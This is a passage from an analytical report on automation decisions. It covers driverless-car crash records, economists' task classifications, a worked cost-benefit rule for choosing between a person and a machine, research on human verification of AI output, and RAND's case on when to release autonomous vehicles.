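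By November, Cybercabs had been in eight reported crashes. The four in the robotaxi service happened at 5 mph or less and injured nobody. In one, the car drove over a raised edge in a parking lot, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. Two of these caused minor injuries, and one happened at 53 mph. Tesla withheld the written descriptions of all four test-car crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or somebody else was at fault.

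Tesla's driverless service has started in small areas and at low speeds, unlike the driver-assistance system the company sells. That fits the recommendation to begin with an easier operating domain, but the record so far can't show whether a car with only cameras could match Waymo in harder traffic.

### Which parts of the "too complex" claim hold up

The claim is wrong if it means that a learned system can't drive among the public more safely than people do. Waymo does so on ordinary city streets that were not closed to traffic or rebuilt for it. Avoiding collisions at junctions and with pedestrians takes all the abilities that MIT Sloan Management Review described as difficult to automate, and Waymo has over 90% fewer injury crashes of these kinds than the benchmark.

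Many of the embarrassing failures of driverless cars happened when the car had more time to react. A car beside a school bus can wait for a minute, and one that has stopped for a police officer only has to stay where it is. The difficulty was interpreting the situation correctly and remembering what it implied. Slower tasks, including office work, can have the same difficulty.

Freeway roadworks combine that difficulty with high speed. A car that misreads the cones at 65 mph has little time to recover and may have nowhere safe to stop. The claim has the most support here, because after two rounds of corrections in 2026, Waymo still couldn't show that its cars would reliably keep out of closed lanes.

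Brooks's narrower claim, about restricted areas and unusual cases, has proved more accurate than his general one. Waymo responded to floods and roadworks by withdrawing from the places where they were a problem. But Brooks expected early services to run mostly in areas closed to other traffic, whereas Waymo's cars, which now provide over half a million trips a week, drive among other traffic.

Vance's distinction between average and worst-case performance is still useful, although the record no longer supports the pessimism about driving. Driverless cars can have a low average rate of serious crashes without behaving reliably in every unusual situation. A city deciding whether to admit them needs to examine both average and worst-case performance for each company. Avride's cars crashed repeatedly even with safety monitors inside, so Waymo's results don't guarantee similar results from another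 developer.

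## Costs and benefits: choosing which tasks to automate

Even a machine with an excellent safety record may not be worth using. Automating a task saves the cost of having a person do it, but adds the costs of the machine, of checking its work and of the errors that get through. Economists have studied the savings more than the errors, so the tasks they expect machines to take over are not always safe to automate.

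### Tasks with rules that people can write down

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) was for years the standard account of which tasks computers take over. It defined a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping and repetitive assembly were routine, but driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not, because nobody could write down the rules people use to do them.

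Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of American occupations with employment records from 1960 to 1998 and ranked each year's work against the jobs of 1960. Routine office work rose from the 50th percentile to the 52nd by 1970, then fell to the 44th by 1998. Work that required analysis and judgement rose to the 59th. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, as the theory predicted.

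Nonroutine manual work, which includes truck driving, also fell, from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Computers could do hardly any of this work at the time, and most of the fall came before 1980, so a kind of work can decline without machines taking it over.

Learned systems don't need written rules, so they have weakened the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. The 2003 paper listed medical diagnosis and legal writing as nonroutine, and people now ask language models for help with both. In a footnote, the paper credits the economist Herbert Simon with an observation that has held up better, that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility, which is how driverless metros work.

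The theory was about jobs and wages, so it doesn't separate safe tasks from dangerous ones. Deleting old files, for example, is routine but can be dangerous.

### Easy and hard tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, divided tasks differently in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024, published in 2025). A task is easy for AI to learn if success is observable and follows fairly directly from the action, as in his example of boiling an egg. It is hard if the right action depends on many details of the situation and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the patient may recover for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

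Driving fits neither group neatly. Anybody can see whether a car has crashed, but the crash may depend on many earlier decisions and on what other people did. A task can also be easy to learn even though mistakes in it can be hard to reverse. Releasing a payment looks easy by this definition, since a wrong payment eventually shows up in the accounts, but the money may be gone by then.

Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity. He took about 20% of the work in the American economy as exposed to AI, and assumed that automating about 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the total, would pay for itself within ten years. He estimated that automation would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment.

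He thinks even this is too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from easy tasks. If hard tasks are assumed to bring smaller savings, the figure falls to about 0.53%.

Other economists have challenged the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework in 2024 with different estimates from the literature, and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the original estimate. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a system for each use. A language model needs much less adapting. The savings estimates came from experiments with language models from 2022 and 2023. If the share of tasks and the average saving both doubled, the ten-year gain would quadruple to about 2.6%.

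Critics also object that the calculation leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu doubts that these will matter much within ten years. The total is therefore very uncertain, but his distinction between easy and hard tasks doesn't depend on it.

### When automation saves little

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only just good enough to replace a worker. Self-checkout tills are a common example. Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it and $9.50 when a machine does. Automating it saves the employer 50 cents, but the worker loses $10 of pay and the economy produces almost nothing extra.

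Starting with easy tasks may bring little benefit, because an easy task may already be cheap to do by hand or may be only a small part of a job. If entering invoices takes 10% of a clerk's week, automating it completely raises the clerk's output by at most 11%.

Small savings can still add up. A company that handles 10 million invoices a year would save $5 million by cutting the cost of each by 50 cents. The objection is strongest against choosing tasks only because they are easy. A harder task with a large wage bill or many costly human errors may be worth much more effort.

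### A rule for comparing a person with a machine

The savings and the errors can go into one comparison. Automate a task when

w + hL > c + s + m(1 − r)L

The left side is the full cost of having a person do the task once: their pay, w, plus the expected loss from their mistakes, which is their error rate, h, times the loss from one error, L. The right side is the full cost of using a machine, including the running cost, c, and the cost of checking and repair, s. The machine makes errors at a rate of m, but somebody catches a share r of them in time, so errors that cause a loss occur at a rate of only m(1 − r).

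The table shows three worked examples. The figures are illustrative, though the crash rates are close to the real rates for human drivers and Waymo. "Coding" an invoice means choosing which account to charge it to.

| | Coding an invoice | Releasing an irreversible payment | Driving a taxi one mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's cost, w | $2.00 | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Person's error rate, h | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
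| Loss per error, L | $20 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Running cost, c | $0.05 | $0.05 | $1.50 |
| Checking and repair, s | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Machine's error rate, m | 4 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 in a million |
| Share caught in time, r | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| **Total with a person** | **$2.40** | **$10.00** | **$2.30** |
| **Total with a machine** | **$0.65** | **$26.05** | **$1.94** |

Automating the invoice task easily passes the cost-benefit test, even though the machine makes twice as many errors as the clerk, because errors are cheap and the clerk's time is most of the cost. If the checks still caught three quarters of the errors at the same cost, the machine could get 39% of invoices wrong before the clerk became cheaper.

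The payment fails the test, even though it looks simpler than the invoice because someone only has to compare a few details and press a button. The machine's uncaught errors cost $25 per payment on average, far more than the person's pay. An accuracy of 99.9% is not good enough here, and language models occasionally make mistakes on easy items.

There are two ways to make the payment pass. One is to hold the money for a day so that somebody can confirm the account with the recipient. If this raises the share of errors caught to 95% and the cost of checking to $2, the machine's total cost falls to $4.55.

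The other is to automate only the smaller payments. Rearranging the rule gives the largest loss at which the machine is still cheaper:

L = (w − c − s) / (m(1 − r) − h)

If the loss from an error is the amount paid, the machine is cheaper for payments up to about $9,900, and a person should release anything larger. The formula applies only when the machine lets through more errors than the person does. When it lets through fewer, as in the driving case, higher stakes favour the machine.

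Driving passes the test because human crashes are expensive. Excluding crashes, the driver costs $1.50 a mile and the machine $1.80, so the company would keep the driver. Crashes add 80 cents a mile for the driver and 14 cents for the machine, bringing the totals to $2.30 and $1.94. A driverless taxi that was only as safe as a person would cost $2.60 a mile and fail the test.

It would also fail for somebody who enjoys driving their own car and doesn't count the time as a cost, because their total would be just 80 cents a mile.

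### How the rule can mislead

The error rates are the hardest figures to obtain. Suppose the payment system handles 1,000 test payments without a mistake. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would bring its total cost to about $76 per payment. The system would have to handle about 8,400 independent payments without an error for the company to be reasonably confident that it passed.

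The rule also uses averages, but a machine's errors often occur in clusters. If a program misreads one supplier's new bank details, it may send 20 wrong payments of $50,000 each before anybody notices, and the company loses $1 million in a morning. A lower average cost isn't enough reason to automate if the business couldn't survive such a loss.

The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. If a taxi company pays only a quarter of what crashes cost, the driver's total falls to $1.70 a mile and the machine's to $1.84, so the company keeps its drivers even though the machine would be cheaper when everyone's losses are counted. With payments, the distortion can go the other way. If a company can leave 90% of the loss with its customers, a person costs it $5.50 and the machine $3.55, so it automates a task that fails the test when customers' losses are included.

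### Who checks, and how carefully

The rule treats the share of errors caught as fixed, but that share depends on how carefully people check. Checking can also take longer than people expect. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that include AI, Bara (2026) points out that AI can write a 20-page report in seconds, while validating it takes hours. Companies buy AI to relieve their most skilled staff, but finding its mistakes takes the same skills.

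Bara cites a finding that senior developers were about 19% slower on complex tasks when they used AI, because of the time they spent verifying. The figure matches a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation, in which 16 experienced developers used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about current tools.

A worker who is free to decide how carefully to check may choose badly for the employer, even without being lazy or overconfident. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this with a mathematical model. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand and may still get it wrong. In the notation of the decision rule, the chance of a wrong final result is

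m(1 − r) + m·r·h

The second term is missing from the simpler rule. For the invoice it adds about one cent.

Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best choice is always to do all the work manually, delegate it all without checking, or delegate it all with checking. The benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is better still. A tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can therefore switch all the work from one arrangement to another. The switch is more gradual if each further task is harder to delegate than the last.

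The numbers in their example show how the employer can lose. The worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose a task takes 2 units of effort by hand. If the worker delegates it to the AI without checking the output, they save 2 units and lose 1.4 from the lower success rate, a net gain of 0.6. The employer saves 0.6 but loses 2.6, a net loss of 2.

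The result changes when the worker is good at spotting errors. If checking takes 0.7 units of effort and catches 59% of the AI's errors, the employer is about 1.7 units better off than with manual work.

A more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 unit of effort per task but can't spot any of the AI's errors. With an AI that is 65% accurate, this worker does the tasks by hand. If the accuracy rises to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for the worker, and the employer loses 1 unit per task. In this example, any accuracy between about 68% and 74% leaves the employer worse off than having no AI. Above that range, the AI is close enough to the worker's own 75% accuracy for the saved effort to make up the difference.

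These results come from a model, and there is little evidence that real workers behave this way. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right and the AI got 14. With the AI, the clinician got 15 and took about two thirds as long. This is consistent with giving up some accuracy to save effort, but differences of two or three cases could easily be chance. The researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's inputs, not to test it.

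In the model, an employer that can observe checking can remedy this by paying workers directly for it, which leads more of them to delegate and check the output. The employer still has to find out whether workers are reading the output or just keeping it open on the screen.

### Lists of task characteristics

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics that affect whether a task is suitable for delegation, but does not combine them into one formula. The table matches them to the terms of the decision rule. The matching and the assessments of how well the evidence supports each characteristic are this report's judgements, not part of the proposal.

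| Characteristic | Where it enters the rule | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | L | True by definition, but somebody has to estimate the loss |
| Verifiability | r and s | Experiments in which people caught more errors when checking was easy |
| Reversibility | L and r | Mostly accidents, such as Knight Capital's trades |
| Uncertainty | m | Tests in which robots failed after small changes to a scene |
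| Complexity, duration | m | Theory and tests of longer tasks, with exceptions |
| Reliance on context | m, and L if private data could leak | Mostly judgement |
| Subjectivity | Makes m hard to define | Mostly judgement |
| Cost, resources needed | c | Ordinary accounting |
| Legal and ethical limits | Can rule a task out whatever the totals | Law and judgement |

The proposal usefully separates tasks that sound alike. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, but sending the email or deleting the entry isn't. A company can often delegate the reversible step and keep the irreversible one. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so it matters little who or what wrote it, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted researcher or expensive supervision.

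Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the cost of monitoring can make people the cheaper choice for tasks with serious consequences. The payment example shows how this can happen. But the machine's error rate relative to the person's matters as much as the seriousness of the consequences, as the driving example shows.

Bara's framework is more practical. It gives teams a model for deciding what to delegate and levels of autonomy they can raise or lower, and it assigns every AI output a named human owner. It draws on older research, including Bainbridge's work on operators who lose their skills. However, Bara demonstrates the framework only on an invented team and leaves field tests to future work, so nobody yet knows whether it reduces mistakes or only adds paperwork.

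Neither proposal removes the need to measure. Two managers could agree that a task is "moderately verifiable" and still disagree about whether reviewers catch 50% or 90% of its errors. The payment passes the test if reviewers catch 90% of errors but fails if they catch only 50%.

### What people already bring to AI

People already choose which tasks to give AI without a framework. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026 in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. An AI classifier rated how much was at stake in each conversation, based on whether the work was reversible, who would see it and how much harm an error could do.

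| Level | Meaning | Share of conversations with a task to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private and fully reversible | 20% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes, partly reversible or kept within a team | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has a high internal cost | 44% |
| High stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

The top two levels of stakes make up 56% of the conversations that contained a task to rate. Since 34% of all conversations contained no such task, the top two levels make up about 37% of the total. Legal and financial guidance had the most at stake, with about 24% of its conversations in the top level, and academic coursework had the least.

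Users were more careful when more was at stake. The share who mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% when the stakes were lowest to 13% when they were highest, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. People were most likely to leave nearly everything to the AI when they wanted a slide deck, a converted document or a spreadsheet, where errors are easy to catch. Many users seem to roughly follow the proposal to start with forgiving tasks without being told to.

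The ratings are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The researchers compared the classifier's labels with their own on ten conversations for each quality they measured. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the classifier's instructions until they all matched. They report no test on new conversations, so the classifier's true accuracy may be well below 100%.

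The study also measured the importance of the work rather than the risk of the AI's part in it. In a chat, the person usually takes the final action and so has a chance to catch errors. Someone who asks for help with a contract, for example, can read the draft, show it to a lawyer or throw it away. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, which can change files and run programs themselves. A similar study of agents would show much more about how often people let AI take actions that can't be undone.

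### Should the public wait for nearly perfect machines?

A user who relies on a bad contract draft mostly risks their own money, but a driverless car also puts strangers at risk. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known case for accepting that risk early. They modelled 500 possible futures to compare releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

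RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

- In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve to 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070.
- In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

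Waiting didn't save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 modeled futures, and in most it also led to more deaths in the short run. Cars introduced earlier start preventing deaths sooner, and the model assumes that software improves faster when more cars are on the road.

The second reason is less certain than the first. A fleet can learn from its own driving, but developers also use simulators and test drivers, so wide release may improve the cars less than the model assumes. The model's dates have also passed, and nobody could buy such a car in 2020. The figures are therefore useful for comparing policies but not as a forecast.

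Confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate would take billions of miles of driving, so nobody could do it before wide release. A regulator that wants evidence beforehand has to ask for a larger improvement or rely on data from less severe crashes.

Kalra doesn't recommend releasing driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. A crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry and leads to more deaths in the end, so she thinks the right answer is probably somewhere in between. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, and says this had no influence on the report.

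The total number of deaths does not show who dies. Suppose 1,000 people die on a region's roads each year, 820 of them in vehicles and 180 on foot. Driverless cars cut deaths in vehicles to 700 but raise deaths on foot to 200. The total falls by 10%, which meets RAND's standard for early release, but pedestrian deaths rise by 11%. The passengers who chose the cars are safer, while pedestrians bear an added risk they did not choose.

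Waymo's record isn't like this, since its cars injure fewer pedestrians too. But another company's could be, and an overall crash rate wouldn't show it.

The gains and losses can also come at different times. If early self-driving cars are worse than human drivers in some conditions, the people they hit in the first few years don't benefit from later improvements to the software. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) raises the question of how to weigh small early risks against larger later gains, but that question can't be answered with a model of total deaths.

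Economists' standard reply to this kind of objection is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. The decision rule makes the same assumption because it adds everyone's costs together. But the test doesn't require the winners to actually pay the losers, and no payment can compensate someone who has died.

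A city can reduce the unfairness without waiting for self-driving cars to be perfect. It can require separate crash figures for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and stop a service from expanding if any of these groups is worse off than with human drivers. It can also make the company pay the full cost of the injuries its cars cause, so that the company has a financial reason to protect people outside the car. Both measures would delay some services, and by RAND's reasoning delay also leads to deaths, but it is easier to justify when the risk falls on people who had no say in it.
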